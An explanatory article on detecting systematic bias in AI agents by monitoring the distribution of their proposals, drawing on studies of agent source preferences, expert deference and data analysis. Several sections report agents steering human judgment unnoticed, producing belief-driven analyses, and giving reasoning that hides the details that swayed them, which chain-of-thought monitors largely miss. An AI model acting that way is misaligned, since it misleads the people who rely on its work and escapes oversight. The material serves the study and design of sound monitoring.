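# Monitoring the Distribution of an AI Agent's Proposals to Detect Systematic Bias

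## How a bias can be invisible in each case and plain in the total

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a company's ordering software, and takes or recommends actions along the way. A proposal is anything the agent puts forward, such as a purchase, a shortlist of job candidates, a code change or the result of a data analysis, whether or not a person has to approve it. A session is one run of the agent on one task, from instruction to result. Sessions accumulate far faster than anyone can read them. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based one study of its coding agent on about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

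The usual way to supervise an agent is case review, in which a person or another model judges a single proposal or session on its own merits. Distributional monitoring instead compares the pattern across many proposals with an expected pattern. This is useful because an agent can consistently favor one kind of option even when every proposal it makes is defensible.

Such a lean is a systematic bias, meaning a consistent tilt in one direction caused by some feature of the input, the agent or its setting. The term is neutral here. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models picked a seller for a given product on Amazon. The models leaned toward good ratings and low prices, even when not told to. Amazon's own BuyBox algorithm, which picks the default seller, leaned heavily toward goods that Amazon itself sells or ships. Both leans are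 systematic biases, though a shopper would probably welcome the one toward low prices and might resent the one toward Amazon. Counting the choices doesn't show whether a lean is desirable.

A bias can show up in the record as skew or drift. Skew is a lasting difference between the actual and expected patterns of proposals. Drift is a change in the pattern over time. An agent that has favoured one supplier since its launch has skew but no drift, so comparing this month with last month will not reveal the bias.

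### How little one proposal reveals

Suppose a purchasing agent proposes supplier A or supplier B for 200 orders a week that either could fill. The company expects it to propose A for 50% of them, but the agent's true rate is 60%. A reviewer could learn very little about that difference from a single proposal.

Under Bayes' rule, each observed proposal multiplies the odds that the agent has the bias by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that proposal if the agent has the bias divided by its probability if it does not. The ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when the agent proposes A and 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it proposes B. Someone who began at even odds would move to a probability of about 55% after seeing an A and about 44% after seeing a B.

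These are very small steps. The codebreaker Alan Turing measured evidence in decibans, and judged one deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 4, to be roughly the smallest difference in likelihood that a person can perceive. *Anyone who doesn't agree must be a Marxist!*, a blog post from the Cultural Cognition Project, notes that he based this threshold on long experience of codebreaking, not on an experiment. A proposal of B is almost exactly one deciban of evidence against the bias, and a proposal of A is slightly less than one deciban in its favour. So even a reviewer who was looking for this lean and knew its size could barely notice it, if at all, in a given case.

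The evidence does add up, though. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182 and that of 0.8 is −0.223, and an agent with the 60% bias produces the first value 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time:

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020

The expected evidence per case is 0.0201 natural-log units. Going from even odds to odds of 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or about 4.6 units, which is about 229 cases. At 200 orders a week, a lean that nobody could see at the start would be fairly plain in just over a week.

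On average, the bias would be plain in a week's total, but luck matters a good deal in any single week because the evidence from one case typically swings by about 0.2 in either direction, ten times the average gain. If A gets 120 of 200 orders, the odds of bias rise by a factor of about 56. If A gets 110, the week provides almost no evidence either way, because a 50% agent and a 60% agent are about equally likely to produce that count. An agent with a true rate of 60% will give A 110 or fewer orders in about one week in twelve.

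The number of cases also depends steeply on the size of the lean:

| True share of A | Factor if A chosen | Factor if B chosen | Expected evidence per case | Cases to reach 100 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | about 920 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.020 | about 229 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.082 | about 56 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.368 | about 13 |

Halving the bias from ten percentage points to five quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. An attentive purchasing manager might notice a 90% preference in a couple of days without any statistics, but to detect a 55% preference, the company needs more than a month of orders and someone to count them.

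This analysis makes detection look easier than it is likely to be. It assumes that someone knows the size of the suspected bias in advance, that 50% is the correct baseline, and that each proposal is independent of the others. In practice, any of these assumptions could be wrong.

### Why correct verdicts carry no information

Suppose a reviewer asks whether each proposal is acceptable. Both suppliers can fill every order, so the correct answer is yes whether the agent proposes A or B. An agent with a 60% lean gets a yes every time, and so does an agent with no lean. The likelihood ratio of a yes is therefore 1, and its logarithm is zero. The sum of these logarithms is still zero after 229 proposals, or after a million.

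Hiring better reviewers would not help. Real reviewers do make mistakes, and in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) programmers were often highly confident while missing silent defects in an agent's work. But the reviewer in the purchasing example makes no mistakes and still misses the bias, because the question they are asked is about each purchase separately. The evidence of bias is in the supplier names, which an approval log discards if it stores only "approved".

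Something similar to the purchasing example happens in real systems. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 agent models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers and let them search the web. They compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results but came from different websites. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains, and the models largely agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart to an average shopping site, by 11 to 25 percentage points. A person who checked any one of these picks would probably have found a product that fitted the request.

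The preference also persisted when the options were not equal. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agents chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). With the sites reversed, they chose it 2% of the time, and between two neutral sites, 19%. So a preference that looks harmless when the options are equal can also leave the user with a worse item when they aren't.

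An agent's bias can depend on the user as well as the seller. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had a language model write everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options each, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. Agents then decided in the role of invented people from different social groups. In 20 scenarios that offered a formal channel (such as an online portal) and an informal one (such as a text message), Native American and Pacific Islander characters took the formal option 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. Someone reviewing a single decision, such as texting a childcare provider, would have no reason to flag it. The atlas holds 506 scenarios with a disparity, across all 17 areas of daily life in an American time-use survey. But the researchers looked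 for disparities and rewrote scenarios that failed to produce one, so the count shows how widely such biases occur, not how often.

### What each method can see

Case review is still necessary because a large single error can be hard to see in the averages. If the purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs when the office needs 100, a reviewer who opens that proposal will see the error at once. In the weekly figures, it is one order out of 200 and moves A's share by at most half a percentage point, which is well within the normal variation.

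An aggregate also can't reveal a bias in something it doesn't count. In an experiment from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents analysed data under an instruction to pick, among defensible methods, the result that best supported a given hypothesis. Judging only by the distribution of one agent's numerical estimates, a reader would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect, but the same agent's written conclusions showed near-complete compliance with a request to manufacture support. The estimates were the obvious thing to tabulate, and someone had to read the conclusions to learn that the tally should have covered those as well.

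Public health offers an example of individual case studies and pooled reports working together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts how doctors first noticed, through case studies, that inflammation of the heart muscle seemed common after COVID-19 vaccination. Only later analysis of pooled reports in VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, showed that the added risk fell on younger men. The paper contrasts VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires the bank to respond. Academics who analysed the complaints together found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no further enforcement or legislation that has come from the database's insights.

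The people affected face the same limit. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rejected loan applicant may have no way to know whether the rejection was a one-off or part of a pattern until someone compares it with other people's. Supplier B's sales manager is in the same position after losing one order, because every lost order has an ordinary explanation.

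### From factory inspection to machine-learning operations

Manufacturers met this problem a century ago. *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, a history by the US standards institute NIST, traces the field to a memorandum of 16 May 1924, in which Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first control chart, a plot for telling a real change in a process from ordinary variation. In the memo, which Hunter reprints in *The First Control Chart*, Shewhart proposed a form of inspection report that would show whether variations in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. Two colleagues at Bell, H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig, worked out the statistics of sampling inspection, in which a factory accepts or rejects a whole lot based on a sample. Both methods judged a process or a lot rather than a single part. A factory inspector still had one advantage over the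 purchasing company, because a specification made each part either good or defective, while none of the purchasing agent's proposals is defective.

Software engineers also took up continuous monitoring. By 2008 they were settling on DevOps, a set of practices that builds automated testing into development and delivery, and MLOps later extended the idea to machine-learning models, according to the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Some firms now use the term AgentOps.

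*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), an influential paper by engineers at Google, recommends monitoring what it calls prediction bias. In a healthy system, the distribution of predicted labels should usually match the distribution of labels observed afterwards. If a spam filter marks 30% of messages as spam and only 20% turn out to be spam, we can tell that something is wrong without knowing which messages the filter misjudged.

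Sculley and colleagues acknowledged that a model can pass this check by ignoring its input and reproducing the average rates. A purchasing agent that tossed a coin for every order would also pass. Opposite biases can cancel out too. If the agent proposes A for 70% of orders in the north and 30% in the south, and the regions are equally busy, the total is 50%, which looks unbiased. As a remedy, Sculley and colleagues suggested slicing the figures, which means computing them separately for subsets that share a feature, such as a region or a user group.

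They also recommended action limits, which are hard bounds on what an automated system may do, such as how many items it may bid on. Reaching a limit triggers an alarm and a human investigation. The limits have to be broad enough not to trip by accident, so they catch runaway behaviour but miss modest biases. A rule that no supplier may get more than 150 of the week's 200 orders would stop a software fault that sent everything to A, but it would practically never trip on an agent that gives A about 120. In an extreme example of a runaway system from the same paper, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

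### Three kinds of drift

MLOps practitioners have several names for change over time, and it is easy to muddle them.

Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs X, written P(X), such as a rise in urgent orders or the arrival of orders from a new branch. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer Y for a given input, written P(Y|X). For example, A begins to deliver late, so an order that belonged with A in March belongs with B in June. Output drift is a change in the distribution of the system's own answers, here the share of proposals that go to A.

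Output drift is usually the easiest of these to measure, since the proposals are in the log, but its cause is harder to determine. Suppose the agent proposes A for 80% of urgent orders, because A is nearer, and for 40% of routine ones. If a quarter of orders are urgent, A's share is 50%. If urgent orders rise to half, A's share becomes 60%, although the agent treats each kind of order as before. This is a mix shift, a change in the kinds of task that arrive. An update to the underlying model could produce the same 60%.

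A flat line can also be misleading. If A's deliveries get worse and the agent keeps giving A half the orders, there is concept drift but no output drift, and the problem is that A's share has stayed the same. Only information from outside the agent's proposals, such as delivery records, would reveal this.

### What agents add

The prediction-bias check needs correct labels, which never become available for many agent tasks. When the purchasing agent sends an order to A, the company learns how A performed but not how B would have performed. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, list the lack of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring deployed systems. Some tasks have no unique correct answer even in principle. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) makes this point about data analysis, where one scientific question rarely determines one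 method. When many methods are defensible, a human or artificial analyst can favour those that give a preferred result, and agents make that kind of selection easier to carry out and harder to detect. Without correct answers, the monitor has to compare the agent's proposals with an expectation from another source, and its findings depend heavily on the choice of that expectation.

The output is also free-form. A computer can directly count the two labels a spam filter emits, but an agent may produce three paragraphs of reasoning, a spreadsheet and an email to a supplier. Someone has to decide which part of that counts as "the choice" before there is a distribution to examine. Rao and colleagues also note that the same agent with the same instruction may produce different results on two runs. An agent's tendency is therefore a rate, which a single run can't establish.

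The steps in a session also depend on each other. The agents in the study of web sources wrote a search query, read up to ten results, and either selected something or searched again. Bias could enter at any of these points, and an early bias constrains every later step. If the first query returns only A's catalogue, there is nothing wrong with the final choice of A. Someone watching the session live would have to keep track of what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as a large and heterogeneous stream of information. Dependence also weakens the arithmetic above, because twenty proposals from one search are not twenty independent observations, and 229 such proposals may provide far less evidence than 229 separate orders.

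Approvals can also influence what the agent proposes next. Suppose the purchasing agent consults past orders before it makes a proposal. As managers approve its proposals, 60% of them for A, the order history makes A look like the usual choice. Sculley and colleagues described an equivalent feedback loop in older systems, where a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and warned that such loops are harder to detect when they work gradually. Song and colleagues raise the same possibility for web sources, where agents' existing preferences could become stronger if their selections end up in training data.

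Approvals may also involve little thought. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving requests without much consideration when rushing to deliver something. In the purchasing company's records, a hurried approval looks the same as a considered one. After a few months of such approvals, A's share of the order history would be 60%, and a monitor that used last quarter's orders as its baseline would detect nothing unusual.

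## Experiments on what reviewers and reasoning monitors miss

Experts can adopt an agent's preferences, and so approve its proposals, even when they spend an hour on a problem. Their own account of the decision may not mention the agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured the extent of this influence in a randomized trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026).

### Experts who followed a coin flip

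Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Under that assumption, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with establishing cause and effect. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate a subsidised advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

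The analysts had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each choice had two defensible options, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes some of them. Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. Analysts could compare farms' productivity levels after adjusting for other differences between the farms, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over time.

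For each decision, a coin flip determined which option a participant's agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option and back down if the evidence contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 86% therefore chose a given option when their agent favoured it, and about 14% chose it when their agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Agreement was highest on the measure of productivity (92%) and the weighting (90%), and lower on the method of comparison (82%) and the farms to cover (81%), according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial.

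Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. The Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (Mediafax) says that, among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026). But with 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of experience.

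The trial gives little support for trying to find this influence by asking people how they decided. When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but Obozrevatel notes that the agent had swayed them about as much as it had swayed those who gave it more credit. This doesn't show that the analysts were hiding anything, since people naturally repeat good arguments that persuaded them, and most of the analysts accurately remembered which options they had chosen.

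#### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agents were also randomly assigned which recommendation to favour, and the analysts were harder to sway on this. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. The main statistical model, which adjusts for some characteristics of the participants, estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. This means that an effect this large would occur about 7% of the time if the agent's lean made no difference. Without the adjustment, the p-value is 0.037. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article sceptical of the headline figure, points out that both values come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them. The trial therefore does not settle whether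 the agent's direct advice on the recommendation had any effect.

The researchers' explanation is that by this stage the analysts had an estimate of the productivity gain and could compare it with the board's threshold. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's leans on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A reviewer who checked whether a recommendation followed from its estimate might well have found that it did, because the agent had already influenced the decisions behind the estimate.

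#### Does it matter if both options were defensible?

The 86% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often experts defer to agents in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' leans to measure the effect. They also studied only one task in one profession, with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that mentions a mild preference in passing may have much less influence than one instructed to argue for an option.

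TecnoAndroid raises a more basic objection: following a convincing and methodologically sound argument isn't the same as giving up intellectual independence. In other words, no individual analyst made a mistake by agreeing with the agent. This seems right, and it is also why reviewing cases individually can't reveal the bias. As with the two suppliers, a reviewer could have approved all 200 of the trial's analytical decisions. The influence became visible only when the researchers sorted the decisions by the result of the coin flip, which none of the reports included.

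Even a simple count of the chosen options would have missed this influence. Coin flips decided which option each agent favored, so each option would have received roughly half the choices. Outside an experiment, however, everyone who uses the same model may be steered toward the same options. Four choices with two options each allow 16 different analyses. If a shared agent influenced each choice as strongly as in the trial, and the choices were independent, about 55% of analysts would end up with the same analysis. The researchers warn about this kind of false consensus, which would look like independent confirmation.

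The purchasing company could use the same figures to estimate how much its managers' review reduces the agent's lean. Suppose managers can change the supplier before an order goes out, and they keep the agent's choice 86% of the time, whichever supplier it is. If the agent proposes A for 60% of orders, A will receive 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 57%, of the final orders. The managers would remove a little over a quarter of the lean. They would also make the rest harder to detect, because reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 440 final orders on average, compared with 229 of the agent's original proposals.

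These findings are not a reason to stop using the agent. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of 11 others who chose to work without one. Those who worked without an agent had less experience on average, so the agent may account for only part of the difference. But if agents do reduce obvious errors, finding no errors in case review becomes weaker evidence that the work is free of systematic bias.

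### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A reviewer who can't find a bias in an agent's answers might look for it in the agent's reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before answering, and a second model can monitor this chain of thought for signs of trouble. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested whether a monitor would notice when an irrelevant detail had affected the answer. In an implicit-influence setting, nothing in the prompt tells the model to use the detail or to hide it. For example, a user asking for help with a flight might mention that people have criticised one of the airlines for its labour practices.

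They gave four kinds of task to seven reasoning models, including three Claude 4.5 models and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b:

- In 24 everyday scenarios, a model chose between two options, such as two flights. The researchers recorded its usual choice, added a detail that pushed against that choice, and checked whether the model switched.
- A model rated essays, job candidates, medical cases or creative writing from 1 to 10, with or without an irrelevant detail, such as the fact that a poet is vegan.
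- A model answered very hard multiple-choice questions after seeing worked examples in which the correct answer always appeared in the same position.
- A model picked a software library for a coding task, with or without a comment about, for instance, a colleague's preference.

The GPT-5-based monitor had an easier task than a real reviewer would, because it was given the reasoning and a description of the exact detail to look for, and only had to decide whether that detail had played a part. In the everyday choices, it still detected the influence in only 16% of the cases where the model had switched. In the other 84%, a reader would typically have found an argument about price or convenience, with no sign that the remark about labour practices had mattered.

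The results varied a lot by task. Duzan and Cooper Stickland also calculated a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a monitor for catching real influence and for not reporting influence where there is none. The score was 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.18 for multiple-choice questions, 0.49 for ratings and 0.81 for coding. A team that tested such a monitor only on its coding agent could therefore trust it far too much for purchasing or hiring.

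#### Why the ratings needed statistics

In the everyday choices and the coding tasks, the researchers could see a change directly because the model switched from one option to another. Changes in ratings are harder to interpret because a model may give the same CV a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next for no particular reason. A 7 that appears alongside an irrelevant detail therefore doesn't prove that the detail raised the rating.

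The researchers therefore compared average ratings with and without each detail. They kept a detail only if it moved a model's average by at least half a point and the difference was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. This correction makes the test stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons, because when many details are tested, some will seem to matter by chance. The details they kept included a patient's mention that Mercury was in retrograde and a statement that the grader's boss had written the essay.

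The bias in the ratings could be measured only as a difference between two averages, which makes the monitor's failures in that task a bit hard to interpret. If a detail raises the average by half a point, the model might still have given the same rating without it on many individual runs, and a monitor that detected no influence on such a run may have been right. The experiment also can't show how often irrelevant details affect ratings in general, because the researchers filtered out the details with no clear effect.

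#### When instructions clean up the reasoning and leave the bias

Duzan and Cooper Stickland tried telling the model to ignore irrelevant information, using instructions that a developer might write. One told it to focus on practical factors like price and timing, not on details that the user mentions in passing. In the everyday choices, such instructions cut detection from 16% to as little as 5%, but the details still influenced the choices. A developer who judged the instructions by reading the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that they worked.

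Detection improved when the model had to reason to be influenced at all. In one variant, the researchers replaced a single fact about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt: a parent company, its contractor, and the contractor's fine for withholding overtime pay. To react to the fine, a model first had to connect these facts, which it would usually do in writing. On the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% with the single fact to 51% with the chain.

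The monitor may have performed poorly partly because it read only a summary of the reasoning for the three Claude models, which is all Anthropic's interface provides. It had the full text for the other four. The models are also about a year old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. But the general problem isn't limited to details that an experimenter plants. The same paper cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found biases that models didn't mention in their reasoning on decision tasks.

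### The same data, different conclusions

An agent that analyses data can be influenced at many more points than one that chooses between two flights, because it decides which variables to include, which observations to drop and which results to report. Researchers can study the combined effect of those decisions by running an agent many times on the same data and changing only what it believes or what the data are said to describe.

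*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports an experiment in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, analysed data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The researchers gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of a question and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. With 20 agents on each side of each question, the experiment produced 160 reports.

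The agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs on all four questions. For immigration, the researchers could compare the agents with 42 human research teams who had analysed the same survey. The estimates of human teams with pro- and anti-immigration views differed by 0.028 on average, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any relationship between immigration and welfare attitudes, so that part can't have come from the two sides seeing different aspects of a real effect.

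An AI reviewer checked 160 reports for errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137. It passed the two sides at similar rates, so its verdicts gave no sign that one side's work was worse. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged a sample of 40 reports, with three reviewers for each, and 31 passed by majority vote, though the reviewers didn't agree with each other especially well. Both the AI and the human reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper would give, and couldn't see the other 99 models.

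The bias developed in those other models. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened with each round as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it widened again when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents found nearly the same negative association between immigration and welfare support. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence, while the one with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable, so a reviewer who read only one would have little to object to.

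Agents may behave this way only because someone has assigned them a belief. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, avoided this problem by using beliefs the agents already had. He first had four agents compare pairs of propositions and judge which was more likely, for instance that alcohol causes throat cancer or that COVID-19 vaccination does. Then he gave them synthetic datasets in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting, keeping the numbers the same and changing the labels. An agent might see the same 20,000 health records described as a study of alcohol, of vaccination or of an unnamed "exposure X".

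The experiment had 1,800 runs, 150 for each agent in each field. In all three fields, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the labels matched what they already believed, less often when the labels were neutral, and least often when the labels contradicted what they believed. Their numerical estimates followed the same pattern.

This can be reasonable. Someone who sees data linking vaccination to throat cancer has good reason to suspect the data, and Yang accepts that prior knowledge can lead to a better answer. But a client who asks what a dataset shows may not want the agent's opinion of vaccines mixed in, and there is no mention of that opinion in the record. Yang also found some signs of behavior that is harder to justify, where an agent keeps searching or changes its method until the result fits its belief. These signs were clearest in the medical task.

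The medical task is also where case review had the best chance of catching bias. Its records include follow-up visits and medication use, which come after the exposure and may partly result from it. An agent that adjusts for them removes some of the effect it is trying to measure, and a competent reviewer could identify that as a mistake. Reviewers had fewer clear mistakes to find in the election data, because several defensible methods gave answers on both sides of the threshold that the agent had to judge.

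#### How much a clearer task helps

Both studies tested whether a more precise assignment would reduce the bias, with different results. Yang added two versions of the medical task that stated more clearly what the agent should estimate and which variables came after the exposure. The effect of the labels shrank as the agents had less discretion, but some of it remained. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* fixed the quantity to estimate in advance and found gaps similar to those in the original experiment.

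One plausible explanation is that naming the quantity leaves most of the other choices open, whereas Yang's versions also drew attention to the choice that could change the answer. If so, the purchasing company wouldn't gain much from telling its agent to find "the best value". It might gain more from a rule for the choice that determines whether A or B comes out ahead, such as how much more to pay for delivery a day sooner.

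The size of the effect probably also depends on the prompt and the task, since an outright instruction did little to move one agent's estimates in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. A team can test its own agent cheaply. Each analysis in the immigration experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 160 of them would cost roughly $270.

### How many cases an auditor can reach

Some biases produce individual decisions that a reviewer can recognise as wrong. Whether the reviewer catches them depends on how many decisions the reviewer checks. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, studied this in a simulated disaster in which AI agents assigned patients to scarce hospital beds. The cases came in pairs that had the same medical condition and story but differed in one attribute, such as nationality, religion or brand of phone. Arslan counted a pair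 as biased if its two patients received different outcomes.

The simulation covered 2,304 pairs and used only GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. In half of the simulation, one agent assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. In the other half, nine agents divided these jobs, two of them as separate auditors. The bias rates were 6.9% for the single agent and 6.1% for the group, a difference that could easily be chance. The auditing differed more. An agent that checked its own work objected to well under 1% of its decisions, while separate auditors objected to between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy they were checking.

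Arslan then limited the auditors to one review per step of the simulation. The share of biased pairs that they catch is the product of two quantities, coverage (the share they review) and judgment (the share of reviewed pairs in which they spot the bias). The percentages in the paper correspond to the following counts:

| Audit capacity | Biased pairs | Reviewed | Caught | Coverage | Judgment | Missed |
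|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectively unlimited | 38 | 38 | 31 | 100% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| One review per step | 32 | 21 | 18 | 65.6% | 85.7% | 43.8% |

When the auditors were overloaded, they missed more than twice as large a share of the biased pairs. The increase came entirely from lower coverage, since the number of reviews was capped. Arslan had expected the auditors' judgment to get worse too, as research on human auditors under time pressure had suggested, but found no sign of this.

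The evidence on judgment is thin, though. Arslan describes two of the study's other comparisons, bias rates between the single agent and the group and the effect of a change to the audit queue, as underpowered, meaning they have too few cases to confirm or rule out an effect. The same caution applies to the comparison of judgment, which sets 31 catches out of 38 against 18 out of 21. With so few cases, the overloaded auditors' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%, so their judgment could have dropped by ten points without the study detecting it. It would also help to know how often the auditors objected to unbiased decisions, because an auditor that objects to most decisions will catch most of the biased ones even if it can't tell the two apart.

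For the purchasing company, the formula shows when checking more proposals would help. If the agent sometimes chose a supplier that couldn't fill the order, a manager who checked 130 of the week's 200 proposals would miss about a third of these errors and could catch more by checking more proposals. For the lean toward A, judgment is zero, so raising coverage from 65% to 100% would add work without helping the manager detect the lean.

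Where coverage is the problem, reordering the queue may help without adding reviewers. Arslan reran the overloaded condition with the riskiest decisions first, namely those that denied a patient treatment or whose stated reasons named a protected attribute such as religion. Coverage of the biased pairs rose from 65.6% to 91.7%. The share caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but Arslan calls this comparison underpowered too (p = 0.092). The method also relies partly on agents mentioning the attribute that influenced them. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's everyday choices, the reasoning seldom revealed the influence, so ordering the queue by warning signs in the reasoning would have left most of the affected cases at the back.

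## Recording proposals and turning them into counts

To count how often its agent proposes each supplier, the purchasing company has to store every proposal in a consistent form, with enough context to show what else the agent could have proposed. The company should start storing proposals before anyone suspects a bias, because some of that context, such as the price B quoted on a particular morning, may be impossible to recover later.

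### One row for each task

A simple record is a table with one row for each task the agent receives:

| Field | Purchasing example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Options available | A: $412, two days. B: $405, three days | Separates a preference from a lack of choice |
| Choice and stated reason | A, "faster delivery" | Provides the thing to count |
| Task type and context | Urgent, furniture, northern branch | Allows slices and reveals a mix shift |
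| Versions | Model, prompt, search tool, supplier catalogue | Links a change in the pattern to a change in the system |
| Session | Session 8113, proposal 2 of 5 | Shows which proposals may depend on each other |
| Reviewer's decision | Manager switched to B | Separates the agent's choice from the final order |
| Later outcome | Arrived a day late | Gives some evidence of whether the choice was good |

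A company could easily leave the options that the agent didn't choose out of its records, since an ordering system needs only the supplier that got the order. Suppose that either supplier can fill 200 of the weekly orders and only A can fill another 100. An agent that splits the 200 evenly will still propose A for 200 of the 300 orders, or 67%. Without a record of which suppliers could fill each order, nobody can tell this agent from one with a strong preference for A.

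The list should show the options as the agent saw them, in the same order. Song and colleagues knew where each item had appeared, and without that information they could not have separated a preference for certain websites from a habit of picking the first result.

Version numbers should cover the prompt and tools as well as the model, since a change in any of them could alter the agent's choices. The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends linking unusual behaviour to model and configuration updates. It also recommends tracking how often an agent uses each tool and hands a task to a person.

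*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Each run stores the sampled items and the labels a language model gave them, along with the versions of the model, prompt and policy. When the rate jumps, staff can look for the cause with a database query instead of a special study. The system measures content, but the same kinds of records would also help in monitoring agents.

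### Rejected proposals and tasks with no proposal

Suppose the agent proposes A for 120 of the week's 200 orders and B for the other 80. Managers reject a third of the proposals for A because they have started to notice how often it comes up. That leaves 80 accepted proposals for each supplier. A company that kept only accepted proposals would find the 50% share it expected for A. If the managers gave the 40 rejected orders to B, A's share of the order history would be 40%, which would suggest that the agent favors B.

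The rejections are also useful evidence. If managers turn down 40 of 120 proposals for A and none of the 80 for B, they have probably noticed a problem with the proposals for A, even if nobody has said so.

Tasks that end without a proposal need a row too. Suppose the northern and southern branches each send 100 orders, and the agent proposes a supplier for every northern order but returns 40 of the southern ones to a manager as unclear. It might split the orders it does handle evenly between A and B in both regions. The agent would still be biased in which branch it serves promptly, and the evidence would be the 40 rows with no supplier name.

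Such rows can make up a large part of the data. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent failed to respond in 121 of the 381 conversations in one test set. Recording the reason for a missing proposal also helps, because a crash, a refusal and a request for help have different causes and may affect different users.

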